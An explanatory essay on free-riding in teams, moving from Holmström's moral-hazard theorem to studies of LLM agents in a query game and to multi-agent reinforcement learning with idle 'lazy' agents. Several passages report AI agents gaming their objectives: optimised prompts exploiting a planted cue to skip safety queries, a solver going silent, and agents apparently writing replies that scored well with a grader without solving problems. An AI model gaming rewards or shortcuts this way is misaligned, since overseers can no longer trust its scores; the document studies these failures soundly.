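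Suppose two people split their output equally. Each unit of effort adds 12 to the output, and putting in *a* units subtracts *a*² from that person's own payoff, so a little more effort subtracts 2*a* per unit. The pair's combined payoff is highest when each person puts in 6 units, where 2*a* equals 12. But each receives only 6 of the 12, so each stops at 3 units, where 2*a* equals 6.

| Effort | Output | Pay to each | First person, net of effort | Second person, net of effort |
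|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both put in 6 | 144 | 72 | 36 | 36 |
| First puts in 6, second 3 | 108 | 54 | 18 | 45 |
| Both put in 3 | 72 | 36 | 27 | 27 |

In the middle row both people receive 54, as under the unrecorded-labour rule, although one did half as much work as the other.

An uneven split doesn't help. If the first person gets three-quarters of the output, that person puts in 4.5 units and the other only 1.5. The pair's total gain after effort is then 49.5, compared with 54 under the equal split and 72 if both had put in 6.

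Border calls this marginal argument a "fake proof" because it covers only rules under which pay changes smoothly with output. A rule could instead cut pay sharply as soon as output falls short. The full proof covers such rules too, based on how large the cut would have to be. Suppose output falls by 1.2 because one of the two people put in 5.9 units instead of 6. That person saved 1.19 in effort, so a cut of at least 1.19 is needed to deter it. But the shortfall looks the same whoever caused it, so both people's pay has to drop by that much, or 2.38 in total. Under budget balance, total pay can't fall by more than the 1.2 drop in output.

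The difficulty goes away if the team can forfeit money. Each person could be paid 70 if the output reaches 144, and nothing otherwise. If one person puts in 6 units, the other nets 34 by doing the same and can't do better by putting in less. Somebody outside the team has to keep what the members forfeit, and Holmström gives this role to a principal, such as the owner of a firm. But the rule doesn't guarantee effort, because it is also an equilibrium for both to do nothing. If one person does nothing, the other would have to put in 12 units, at a cost of 144, to earn 70.

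The theorem has exceptions. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, finds that when team members dislike risk, a "massacre" contract, which punishes all members but one when output is low, can sometimes bring about efficient effort with a balanced budget. The theorem's proof also relies on members being able to slack off by a small amount. If they can only work fully or not at all, an equal share may be enough to make working worthwhile, which matters in the main experiment with LLM agents.

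### An episode of the query game

In a single-author preprint from July 2026, Malenfant turns the team problem into a text game called the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game. Each of two agents must choose one of four options, whose point values it can see. One option is unsafe, and the agent can't find out for itself which one. The right choice is the safe option with the highest value.

In the preprint's worked example, Agent 1 can choose A (13 points), C (8), B (6) or D (2), and A is unsafe. Agent 2 can choose C (11), A (10), D (7) or B (5), and C is unsafe.

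Each agent can first answer an easy question about its own list, such as which option has the lowest value, and earn 0.35. It can instead pay 0.10 for a query that reveals the unsafe option on the other agent's list. In the example, both agents query. Agent 1 learns that Agent 2 should avoid C, and Agent 2 learns that Agent 1 should avoid A. Each posts an anonymous warning on a shared board, reads the other's warning and makes its final choice. Agent 1 picks C and Agent 2 picks A. Each earns 0.15 for its own correct choice and 0.50 because both were correct. After subtracting the query cost, each ends with 0.55.

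To analyse the incentives, Malenfant assumes that every query leads to a correct warning that the other agent follows, and that an agent without a warning chooses wrongly. The payoffs are then:

| | Agent 2 queries | Agent 2 answers the easy question |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 queries | 0.55 each | Agent 1: −0.10, Agent 2: 0.50 |
| Agent 1 answers the easy question | Agent 1: 0.50, Agent 2: −0.10 | 0.35 each |

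An agent that queries alone ends 0.60 behind the agent it helped. The study's main score, the average of the two, would be 0.20.

At this query cost, Holmström's problem doesn't arise, even though the agents share the team reward equally. If both agents query, one that stops lowers its own payoff from 0.55 to 0.50. A single missing query eliminates the whole team reward, so an agent can't save a little effort and lose only a little reward. But each agent still needs to trust the other to query, because an agent that queries alone gets −0.10, whereas it would get 0.35 if neither queried. Querying therefore raises an agent's payoff by 0.05 if its partner also queries and lowers it by 0.45 if not, so it is worthwhile only when the partner is more than 90 per cent likely to query.

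A higher query cost, *k*, creates the conflict. When both agents query, each earns 0.65 − *k*. An agent that stops querying while its partner continues earns 0.50, made up of 0.35 for the easy question and 0.15 for its own correct choice. Once *k* exceeds 0.15, an agent earns more by stopping while its partner continues. But if both agents stop, each earns only 0.35, which is less than they would earn by both querying if *k* is below 0.30.

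Between these two costs, the agents face a prisoner's dilemma: both do better if both query than if neither does, but each does better still by leaving the querying to the other. At a cost of 0.20, for example, each earns 0.45 if both query and 0.35 if neither does. If only one queries, it earns −0.20 and the other earns 0.50. At costs above 0.30, the pair does better if neither queries.

### How often the models queried

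Malenfant ran this game at nine query costs with five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, and Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra. Each figure in the table comes from 45 episodes.

| Query cost | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Nemotron-3 Ultra | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 100% | 100% | 77% | 49% | 56% |
| 0.10 | 99% | 90% | 48% | 39% | 27% |
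| 0.15 | 99% | 87% | 52% | 36% | 6% |
| 0.20 | 78% | 53% | 53% | 31% | 1% |
| 0.30 | 70% | 46% | 8% | 20% | 1% |
| 0.40 | 4% | 13% | 3% | 24% | 0% |

Malenfant concludes that Sol and Opus switch from querying to the easy question near a cost of 0.30, where querying stops being worthwhile for the pair. But both models query noticeably less as soon as the cost passes 0.15, where querying stops being worthwhile for the individual agent. Opus's largest single drop, 33 percentage points, occurs there. Both considerations seem to affect the models' choices. At costs of 0.20 to 0.30, Sol still queried in 70 to 80 per cent of its decisions, although an agent whose partner queried would have earned more by not querying.

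The figures for Muse need more caution because the program treats an unreadable first move as a choice of the easy question, and so counts it as a missing query. As the cost rose from 0 to 0.40, the share of Muse's agents that produced valid replies throughout an episode fell from 72 to 3 per cent. Muse's agents never earned the reward for the easy question at any cost level, so they weren't withholding queries to collect it.

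Malenfant also tested larger groups, keeping the cost at the original 0.10. The agents form a ring in which each can warn only the next one, and the group earns the team reward only if everyone chooses correctly. Opus queried in 90 per cent of decisions in pairs but in only 15 per cent in groups of ten, where Sol still queried in 96 per cent. If nine partners each query independently at Sol's rate, all nine do so in about 69 per cent of episodes, below the 90 per cent needed to make querying worthwhile. By the payoff formula, a Sol agent in such a group would have earned more on average by answering the easy question.

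The notes in this game are anonymous, but they don't fully hide effort. Only one agent can look up any given case, so an agent that knows the rules can tell who wrote a warning. That may be why naming each note's writer made no consistent difference in tests with thirteen open-weight models. Success fell by 22 percentage points in one model and 16 in another, rose by 4 in a third and stayed at zero in the rest. None of these changes was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Agents also had no way to reward or punish a note's writer, so knowing who it was would have been of little use.

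### The share at which effort pays

In the full game, an agent's decision depends partly on what it expects its partner to do. To isolate the effect of the agent's own stake, Malenfant replaced the partner with a script that always queries, warns correctly and follows any warning it receives, then varied the query cost and the agent's share of the team reward.

For two agents the team reward is worth 1.00 in total. Let α be the agent's share of it. If the agent queries, the pair succeeds and it earns α − *k*. If it answers the easy question, the pair fails and it earns 0.35. It also earns 0.15 for its own correct choice in both cases, because the script has warned it. Querying therefore pays when:

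α > 0.35 + *k*

With an equal split, α is 0.5, and querying stops being worthwhile for the agent at a cost of 0.15, as before. The pair, however, gains from the query at every cost tested. The query secures a reward of 1.00, and even at the highest cost, 0.40, the agent gives up only 0.75, including the forgone 0.35. An agent whose share is below the boundary is therefore in the position that Holmström described.

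Each model made 3,015 decisions across 67 combinations of cost and share. The prompt gave the agent the goal of maximising its own payoff. Separate questions tested whether the model understood which action paid more, and every model answered at least 99.7 per cent correctly.

| Model | Queried when it lost 0.05 | Queried at the boundary | Queried when it gained 0.05 | Queried in all losing decisions | Average distance from the boundary |
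|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 68.9% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.013 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.0% | 2.7% | 99.8% | 0.0% | 0.024 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 46.3% | 0.030 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 66.9% | 79.3% | 99.3% | 70.2% | – |
| Fable 5 | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.9% | – |

The last column compares the predicted boundary with the share at which a model would query half the time, which Malenfant estimated by interpolation. Muse and Fable have no entry because they queried more than half the time in every combination.

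Sol, Nemotron and Opus follow the prediction closely, but the differences between them in this column mean little. All three switch within 0.05 of the boundary, and the exact estimate within that range depends on what a model does when both actions give the same reward. Sol usually queries in a tie and Nemotron usually doesn't, which is enough to produce Sol's 0.013 and Nemotron's 0.024.

The measure also makes Opus look more self-interested than it was. Just below the boundary, Opus usually chose the option with the higher payoff, but it queried more often when the loss was larger. Across all decisions where the effort of querying lowered the model's own payoff, Opus queried in 46.3 per cent and Fable in 97.9 per cent. Both models answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so confusion about which action had the higher payoff is unlikely to explain these choices.

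In their written explanations, the agents often mention the loss and then disregard it. One Fable agent noted that it would earn 0.05 more by not querying, but wrote that it would "not trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain". Many of o3's agents did the opposite in the information-sharing task, where helping was free. As in that task, the explanations may be justifications for the agents' choices rather than causes of them.

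Fable was less generous in the full game, where it queried in only 6 per cent of its decisions at a query cost of 0.15. One difference is that a query always changes what the scripted partner does. The partner chooses the unsafe option without a query and avoids it with one. In the full game, a query helps only if the later steps also go right. Fable's pairs never succeeded there at any query cost, so its effort would seldom have achieved much. An agent's willingness to help at its own expense may therefore depend on how likely the help is to work, though the two versions also differ in other ways.

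### A prompt that made queries unnecessary

Malenfant next tried to improve the models' results by rewriting their prompts with GEPA, an existing method. A language model plays some episodes, reviews a record of its moves and scores, and proposes new instructions, and GEPA keeps those that score best. Malenfant used the pair's average payoff as the score and did not mark in the record which options had been unsafe.

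With the new prompts, Muse's success rate rose from 22.2 to 100 per cent, while its queries fell from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent of decisions. Part of the improvement came from valid replies, which rose from 44 to 100 per cent. Queries fell because the unsafe option has the highest value in every episode of the standard game. No prompt mentioned this, but a model could discover it by comparing scores across episodes. Three separate optimisation runs produced the same instruction for Muse, which was to treat the highest-valued option as unsafe and take the next one.

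An agent that follows this rule needs no warning, so it can also answer the easy question. Both agents then earn 1.00, compared with 0.55 if they query, and Muse's pairs averaged 0.999. The agents in each pair ended equally wealthy with no effort for each other, but neither was exploiting the other, because they would have learned nothing they needed from a query.

That holds only while the cue is reliable. Malenfant kept the optimised prompts unchanged and altered where the unsafe option appeared. Success fell to 12.5 per cent when the unsafe option's placement was unrelated to the options' values, and to zero when the unsafe option was always the lowest-valued one. In the latter case the agents never chose an unsafe option, but they kept avoiding the highest-valued option, which was now the right choice.

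Muse with its original prompt succeeded 89.1 and 100 per cent of the time in the two altered settings, so the task had not become too hard. The reversed setting is easier, because the obvious choice is correct.

GEPA sometimes kept the queries. One of its three prompts for Opus made the agents query every time, and they succeeded in all three settings. The other two prompts used the cue and failed in the same way as Muse's, although all three had scored 100 per cent on success before the change. Sol's optimised prompts kept it querying in every decision, at 0.55 per agent. Malenfant built the cue into the game on purpose, so these results show that optimisation can find such a shortcut, but they don't show how often it would do so elsewhere.

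### Credit for queries that change the outcome

To keep agents from relying on the cue, Malenfant developed a second method, CREDIT (Counterfactual Replay for Evidence-Driven Information Transfer). It still uses GEPA to propose new wording but scores prompts differently.

CREDIT first makes four versions of each training episode. The agents see the same text in all four, but the unsafe option is either the highest-valued or the second-highest on each list. A rule based only on the visible values will be wrong in at least one version, and a prompt's score depends on the version where it does worst.

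CREDIT then replays each episode with a different first move. It compares the result when an agent queries with the best result when the agent answers the easy question instead, and replays the later steps that the change affects:

value of a query = score with the query − best score without it

The scores include the query cost and the 0.35 that the agent gives up. An agent earns credit only if it queries in all four versions and all four values are positive. The credit is the smallest of those values.

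One of Malenfant's examples shows how strict this test is. When both agents query and choose correctly, the average score is 0.55. If one of them answers the easy question instead, the score drops to 0.20 when its partner then chooses wrongly, but rises to 0.775 when the partner guesses right. Querying therefore raises the score by 0.35 in the first case and lowers it by 0.225 in the second. Because it lowers the score in one case, the agent gets no credit for it.

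A new prompt might also fail because the warning is bad or because the partner ignores a good one, and the query would then look useless. CREDIT therefore trains the decision to query, the wording of the warning and the use of the warning in turn, while the program controls the other steps. In a final stage, the agents carry out all the steps themselves.

Malenfant tested CREDIT on five models, with three optimised prompts for each. Muse and Opus queried in every decision and succeeded in every episode, regardless of where the unsafe option was. The table gives their results in the three settings and the percentage of query opportunities in which querying scored better than the best non-query option.

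| Unsafe option | Muse's success with GEPA | Muse's success with CREDIT | Muse's queries that raised the score | Opus's queries that raised the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the highest-valued | 100% | 100% | 40.9% | 100% |
| Unrelated to value | 12.5% | 100% | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| Always the lowest-valued | 0% | 100% | 7.3% | 0% |

Smaller models improved less. OLMo-7B queried in 99 per cent of decisions in the standard setting, up from 24 per cent with GEPA, and its success rate rose from 3 to 42 per cent. It still lost many episodes because agents relayed the wrong warning or didn't use a correct one.

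It is less clear that the credit itself produced these gains. All three Opus runs ended with zero credit, for the reason in the example above. The final stage accepts a set of prompts once its average score reaches 0.60, which is possible without any credit if the agents query, warn and choose correctly. Opus also queried in 90 per cent of decisions before any optimisation. For Opus, the earlier stages are a more likely cause of the change, because they compare worst cases, and in the example the worst result is 0.55 with a query and 0.20 without one.

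Under CREDIT, the agents also made unnecessary effort. When the lowest-valued option was always unsafe, none of Opus's queries improved the score, yet its agents made one in every decision. With its original prompt, Opus had succeeded in every episode of that setting while querying in only 0.3 per cent of decisions.

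## Training agents on one common reward

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, whereas Malenfant's optimised prompts changed only its instructions. A program lets the model try actions, then adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that actions followed by a high reward become more likely. Researchers who train a team this way often give every agent the same reward, based on what the team achieved. An agent has nothing to gain by idling under this common payoff, yet training sometimes produces idle agents.

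### How training produces an idle agent

*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a two-player football team whose reward is the number of goals it scores. Suppose that after some early practice, one player scores with 60 per cent of its shots and the other with 20 per cent. Whenever the weaker player shoots instead of leaving the ball to its teammate, the team's expected reward drops from 0.6 goals to 0.2. Training therefore makes the weaker player less likely to shoot. It then gets too little practice to improve, and the shots it still takes keep lowering the reward. Eventually it stops shooting, and both players receive 0.6 per attack on average.

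Given its accuracy at that point, the weaker player does better to leave the ball to its teammate. With practice it might have become the better scorer, but if it never shoots, there is no data to show this. A common-payoff game can have Nash equilibria that are worse than its best outcome, and training can get stuck in one.

### The "lazy agent" problem

Sunehag and colleagues at DeepMind called this the "lazy agent" problem. They studied it with pairs of agents in simple two-dimensional mazes. In one game, Fetch, the agents collect objects at one end of the maze and carry them back to the other. The team earns 3 points for each pick-up and 5 for each delivery, and it does best when one agent collects while the other returns.

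One way to train such a pair is to have a single learner choose both agents' moves. Each agent has eight possible moves, so the learner has 64 combinations to learn about. Sunehag and colleagues found that this approach could leave one agent active and the other idle, for the same reason as in the football example.

Another way is to train the agents separately and give each the team's reward. However, each agent sees only a few squares around it. If its teammate makes a delivery out of sight, the agent still receives 5 points, and training reinforces whatever it was doing at the time, even standing still.

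Their remedy, value decomposition, keeps the common reward but changes how the agents learn from it. Each agent has a network that assigns a value to each of its possible actions, using only what that agent has seen and done. During training, the program adds the two values together to predict the team's future reward:

predicted team reward ≈ value of agent 1's action + value of agent 2's action

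Training compares the sum of the two networks' values with the rewards the team later receives and adjusts both networks to reduce the error. A network can't predict deliveries that its agent has no information about, so it tends to learn the part of the reward that depends on its own agent. In Fetch, an agent's value rose sharply just before it made a delivery, although the game never identified which agent had earned the points. After training, each agent picks the action that its own network gives the highest value.

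Across seven tasks, with ten training runs of each design, value decomposition did much better than either of the other approaches. But in the version of Fetch with a single narrow corridor, one agent still became idle unless the two shared weights, which let each use what the other had learned. Sharing weights caused difficulties in another game, where one agent's rewards were ten times the other's.

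Adding the values also assumes that the team's reward is roughly a sum of separate contributions. *Learning to Coordinate via Multiple Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes a successor, QMIX, that combines the values more flexibly.

### A planner and a silent solver

Language models can develop the same problem even when they take turns and share all their weights. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied ReMA, an existing system in which two agents solve mathematics problems together. A planner (the "meta-thinking agent") breaks the problem into steps and comments on progress, and a solver (the "reasoning agent") does the calculations. Both agents are the same model with different prompts, and training applies one reward, based on the final answer, to every turn.

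In one of their examples, the problem was to count the ways to arrange the letters of "ELLIPSE". The planner noticed the repeated L but missed the repeated E, and calculated 2,520. The solver's reply was blank. The planner declared the problem finished, and the solver gave 2,520 as the answer. The correct answer is 1,260.

Zhang and colleagues measured each agent's contribution by blocking the model's access to one step of the conversation and checking how much its predictions for the next step changed. A small change means the step had little influence. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During ReMA's training, the solver's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew.

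This measures influence, whether or not it is useful, so a wrong calculation that misleads the planner would score highly. A solver that repeats the planner's words would score low because the planner's original message is still available. The measure is therefore good at detecting blank or copied replies, the kinds the researchers saw.

The effect on accuracy initially seemed small. On MATH500, a pair of 7-billion-parameter models scored 75.0 per cent before training and 74.4 per cent after it, a difference of three problems out of 500. Telling the solver never to leave a reply blank, and the planner not to calculate the answer itself, raised the score to 75.6 per cent. But longer training did more damage, and in another run the pair's training reward fell to zero after about 150 steps.

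### A training objective that favours short conversations

Zhang and colleagues trace the solver's silence to a detail of the training method, a version of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model makes several attempts at each problem, and training reinforces those that score above their average and discourages those that score below it. ReMA's version also divides each attempt's effect on training by the number of turns in the attempt, so that long conversations don't dominate.

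Suppose two attempts begin the same way and both reach the right answer. In one, the solver leaves its reply blank and the conversation ends after two turns. In the other, it does a useful calculation and the conversation takes four. Each turn receives half of the attempt's reinforcement in the short attempt and a quarter in the long one. If the attempts are otherwise alike, training reinforces the blank reply twice as strongly as the calculation. Consistent with this, conversations with blank or copied replies were shorter than others during the first 20 training steps.

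The explanation is less general than the researchers claim. They write that training penalises the shorter of two failed attempts less, but their formula penalises each of its turns more, because it divides the penalty by a smaller number. The objective therefore favours a blank reply only when the attempt succeeds anyway, which is most likely on problems the planner can solve alone.

This cause also differs from the one in the football example, where a weaker player fell behind. The solver has the same weights as the planner, and the model learns to write little when its prompt assigns it the solver's role.

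### Rewarding influence

Their alternative, Dr. MAMR, removes the division by the number of turns and adds two rewards to the one for the final answer. The first is for influence, which the program measures by deleting a step from the conversation and calculating how much less likely the next step becomes. It then averages this figure over steps that express nearly the same idea in other attempts, so that the result depends less on wording. The printed formula reverses the subtraction, which would penalise influential steps, but the surrounding explanation makes the intention clear.

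The second reward lets the solver recover from its own mistakes by discarding its earlier replies and starting again. If the final answer is correct, the restart earns a reward when ignoring those replies makes the answer more likely, and a penalty when it makes the answer less likely. If the answer is wrong, the reward and penalty are swapped.

The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen2.5, a model family released in 2024.

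| Model size | Untrained pair | Pair trained with ReMA | Single agent trained alone | Pair trained with Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 30.6% | 42.6% | 45.7% | 48.1% |
| 7 billion | 50.2% | 52.0% | 55.1% | 58.4% |
| 14 billion | 55.4% | 57.2% | 58.1% | 62.5% |

ReMA's training raised average accuracy despite the idle solver, but the pair did worse than a single agent trained alone. With Dr. MAMR, the pair had higher average accuracy than the single agent at every model size, although at 14 billion parameters the single agent scored slightly higher on two of the easier benchmarks.

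It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from reducing idleness. Dr. MAMR was also trained on extra examples of restarts, which alone could have helped. Without the restart component, however, the 7-billion-parameter pair still scored 50.6 per cent on OlympiadBench, compared with 42.6 per cent for ReMA and 52.3 per cent for the full method. Restoring the division by turns lowered the score to 47.9 per cent, and removing the influence reward lowered it to 45.3 per cent. Dropping the division and adding the reward therefore both improved accuracy, but these comparisons don't measure how much each change increased the solver's contribution.

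Scoring every turn separately doesn't necessarily help. When the researchers added scores from a model trained to grade mathematical reasoning, ReMA's training collapsed after about 30 steps. They suspect that the agents learned to write replies that earned high scores without solving the problems.

### Separate credit for each agent

Several methods from 2026 address credit assignment, which means working out which agent's actions produced the team's result. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) points out that a shared final reward gives two agents the same learning signal even if one contributed little or made the result worse. Its method replaces that signal with an estimate of each agent's effect. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) keeps the team's reward but adds a reward for each agent's estimated contribution and another for using tools well.

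According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), one common kind of such estimates, based on Shapley values, is impractical for large teams because the computation required grows so quickly with the number of agents.

The benefit of separate credit also depends on the task. *COSAC* (2026) trained four small models to answer science questions in turn. When the reward required them to agree on the right answer, the final team reward averaged 0.91 with separate credit and 0.84 with a shared signal. When the reward depended on individual correctness, the shared signal had the higher average, though the difference was within the margin of error. The experiment used only ten questions.

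A more targeted approach rewards the contribution itself. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) gives credit to the parts of a message that share or request useful information, so a useful sentence can earn credit even when the rest of the message is repetition.

### Idle without a private interest

Unlike a withholder in a public goods game, an agent trained only on a common reward has nothing of its own to keep. Training only adjusts the agent's weights in response to team results, which doesn't require the agent to represent how its idleness harms the others. The word "lazy" therefore describes the agent's behaviour but is misleading about the cause.

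Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, trained the same kind of team under both common and individual rewards. Each of four agents received a private number, and the task was to list all four in order. Agents could send messages and choose when to read them. Under the common reward, the team scored if any agent submitted the correct list. Under the individual reward, an agent scored only if its own list was correct, so sending its number helped only the others.

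Teams trained on the common reward succeeded 93 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for those trained on individual rewards. With individual rewards, agents increasingly waited to read the others' numbers before sending their own, and many eventually stopped sending them at all. This is much closer to strategic free-riding, since each agent needs the others' numbers and gains nothing by giving its own. The models were small and Jha and colleagues trained each version only once, but the gap in success rates is large.

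Training on the common reward also reduced idleness in this task. Early in training, about half of the teams included an agent that never sent its number. By the end, every agent sent its number exactly once in about 80 per cent of teams. The training program compared eight teams working on the same problem and reinforced everything the more successful teams did, without estimating each agent's contribution. Since one missing number made a team fail, silence was more common in the failing teams, and training discouraged it. A clumsy attempt to send a number also does less harm than a bad shot at goal, so agents could improve without first lowering the reward.

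A common reward can work for larger models too. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to act as a chief executive and up to eight specialists, giving every agent the same credit. The average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent during training.

However, they discouraged inaction. They penalised teams for hiring fewer specialists than their budget allowed, and set deadlines that made parallel work worthwhile. In some environments where a team could lose points, they excluded from training any attempt that scored exactly zero. Otherwise, doing nothing could have scored better than failed attempts that lost points, and training would have reinforced it. The scores are for whole teams, so they don't show whether every specialist was useful.

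### When one worker is enough

In another of the tasks that Jha and colleagues designed, each agent searches its own copy of a maze, and the team succeeds as soon as one agent finds the exit. No agent is indispensable, but an extra searcher can still improve the odds. If each searcher has an independent chance *p* of finding the exit, the chance that at least one of *n* searchers succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

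A successful team starts with a reward of 1 and loses up to 0.25, in proportion to how much of its total token allowance it used. The table applies this rule to a team of four, assuming that the agents search independently, each working agent uses half of its own allowance, and idle agents use none.

| Each agent's chance of success | Four work | Three work | Two work | One works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
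| 50% | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

When each agent has a 50 per cent chance of success, every idle agent lowers the team's expected reward. When each has a 90 per cent chance, the team does best with two agents idle, because further searches take away more reward than they add. In that case idleness is a sensible division of labour, and a training method that forced all four agents to work would make the team worse off.

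Whether an idle agent does harm may depend on the problem. In the planner-and-solver pair, a blank reply does no harm when the planner has already found the right answer, but on "ELLIPSE" the solver's calculation could have caught the missing E.

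## Payoff rules that make withholding costly

Training can discourage idleness when every agent receives the same reward, because an agent then gains nothing by being idle. Under the equal-split rule, however, an agent gains by withholding, so training it on its own payoff would teach it to withhold. The game's designer can instead change what each agent receives.

### Shares in proportion to contributions

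The simplest repair is to divide the pool in proportion to what each agent put in. In the formula that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use, every agent receives the fraction 1/N of the enlarged pool. Under proportional shares, agent i's fraction is its own contribution divided by the sum of all contributions. The sum cancels, which leaves:

payoff_i = e − c_i + r × c_i

Suppose the four agents start with 10 tokens each and the multiplier is 1.6. If three give everything and one gives nothing, the pool grows from 30 to 48, and each giver ends with 16 while the withholder ends with its original 10. Each token an agent gives now earns it 0.6 tokens, whereas under the equal split it lost 0.6. The givers would also have ended with 16 if all four had given, so the withholder harms only itself.

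The other agents' contributions don't appear in this formula. The rule turns the pool into four private investments that each grow by 60 per cent, so nobody can free-ride on anyone else's contribution. This works only if the benefit is excludable, meaning that the designer can keep it from agents that didn't contribute. A program can easily leave tokens out of one agent's balance, but street lighting reaches everyone on the street, and correcting an error in a shared plan benefits every agent that uses the plan.

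The program also has to observe each agent's contribution, which it can always do in a token game. If it can observe only the team's total output, as in Holmström's setting, it has no basis for setting the shares.

Even a visible contribution can be hard to value. If agents write a document together and the program pays them by the word, an agent that pads its section earns more than one that finds the document's only wrong figure. After Malenfant's optimisation, Claude Opus 4.8 agents queried at every opportunity, including in a setting where no query improved the score. A rule that paid per query would have rewarded those unnecessary queries.

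Proportional shares can also reward more work of the right kind than the group needs. Suppose the group wins the fixed prize of 64 once it supplies 30 units of labour, the prize is divided in proportion to labour, and each unit costs the agent who supplies it 1. If three agents supply 10 units each, they receive about 21.3 each. If the fourth then adds 10 units, it receives 16, for a net gain of 6, and the others drop to 16 each. The prize is still 64, so the group gains nothing from the extra work. Under the equal split, the fourth agent would have had no reason to do it.

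### A reward for agents that work in sequence

When a team of language models produces a single answer, there is no pool to divide by contribution. *Everyone Contributes!* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent an equal share of the team's result plus a bonus for its own work.

Their agents work on a task in a fixed order. The first agent writes a contribution, the next reads it and writes its own, and the last agent's text is the team's answer. In one version each agent sees only its immediate predecessor's text, and in another it sees all the earlier texts. An evaluator scores the contributions, and the reward for agent i is:

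reward_i = −cost_i + (ρ/n) × C − P × [1 if C < B, otherwise 0] + γ × (c_i/B) × C

The cost can be the number of tokens the agent uses. C is the score of the final answer, n is the number of agents, and ρ sets the size of the shared reward, which the agents split equally. P is a fine that every agent pays if the final score falls below a threshold, B. The last term is the bonus, which multiplies the agent's own score, c_i, by the final score, so a good contribution earns more when the team also does well.

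Liang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this game has only one subgame perfect equilibrium, in which every agent contributes and the team succeeds. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which each player's strategy remains a best reply to the others' at every later point in the game, whatever has happened before.

The proof works backwards from the last agent, which contributes as much as it can if its added reward from each improvement in quality outweighs the effort required. The agent before it can foresee this and makes the same comparison for its own work, and so on back to the first agent. The fine must be large enough that no saving in effort makes up for the team's failure.

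One of the conditions requires ρ to be more than n times the highest cost of a further point of quality. If there are three agents and a further point costs each of them at most 2, ρ must be above 6, so an agent's equal share of each point is worth more than 2. If each point of an agent's quality adds a point to the final score, the agent gains by contributing even without the bonus or the fine. This is like a public goods game whose multiplier is larger than the number of players, which poses no dilemma because each player gains by contributing.

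The bonus may matter more in practice than in the proof. The proof in the preprint *Everyone Contributes!* (2025) treats the team's result as the sum of all contributions. In the system, the result is the last agent's score, and later agents may ignore what an early agent wrote. An equal share of the result then gives the early agent little reason to make an effort, but the bonus still rewards it for its own score. The proof also uses a different bonus, which depends on the predecessor's score instead of the final score.

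The theorem also assumes that every agent contributes at least something, on the grounds that a language model always gives some answer to a question. According to the preprint, the equilibrium depends on this assumption as well as on the reward. But in the planner-and-solver pair that Zhang and colleagues trained, the solver sometimes sent a blank reply.

#### Results on standard tasks

Liang and colleagues used three small models, SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Qwen3 (8 billion). They used reinforcement learning on the new reward to train a separate policy for each agent, which guided how that agent's language model responded. The table compares the percentage of problems solved in tests of programming (HumanEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K). In ECON, one of the other methods, a coordinator directs agents that can't see one another's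 work.

| Method | HumanEval | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 alone, with worked examples | 72.6 | 70 | 90 |
| Qwen3 alone, with worked examples | 72.0 | 67 | 92 |
| Majority vote | – | 71 | 84 |
| Debate between agents | – | 66 | 86 |
| ECON | 70.7 | 64 | 89 |
| New reward, agents see one earlier text | 67.1 | 75 | 95 |
| New reward, agents see all earlier texts | 73.8 | 69 | 93 |

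The new method has the best score on every test, but only if one picks the better of its two versions each time. Its lead over the best single model is then about 1 point on programming, 5 on general knowledge and 3 on mathematics.

A comparison with the mechanism switched off shows larger gains. Three copies of Qwen3 working in sequence, each seeing one earlier text, solved 77 per cent of the mathematics problems without it and 94 per cent with it. Since one Qwen3 working alone solved 92 per cent, most of that gain only made up for what the agents had lost by working in sequence. Because the whole mechanism was switched off, the comparison can't show whether an equal share of the reward would have worked as well.

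The last agent's ability made a large difference to the team's score. When SmolLM2 came last, the teams solved 61 to 72 per cent of the mathematics problems, compared with 90 to 96 per cent in every other order. The scores measure only the final answer, so they don't show how much each agent contributed.

### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

Liang and colleagues can set every agent's reward and pay bonuses from outside the group. A platform where agents from different companies meet may not be able to do this. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four mechanisms that add no new payoffs and leave agents free to play as they would without the mechanism.

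One of their games is a three-player public goods game in which each player has one token and the multiplier is 1.5. If all three give, each ends with 1.5. A lone withholder ends with 2 and the others with 1. The four mechanisms change this game as follows:

- **Repetition.** The same agents play again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round, and they see the last three rounds. An agent that withholds now may lose the others' contributions later.
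- **Reputation.** Agents change partners every round and see what their new partners did in recent rounds. A fuller version also shows how those partners' earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation.** Agents can let a mediator choose for them, and they know its rule in advance. It might give everyone's token if all three delegate and withhold otherwise. Delegating then never leaves an agent worse off than withholding, and if the other two delegate it earns 1.5 instead of 1.
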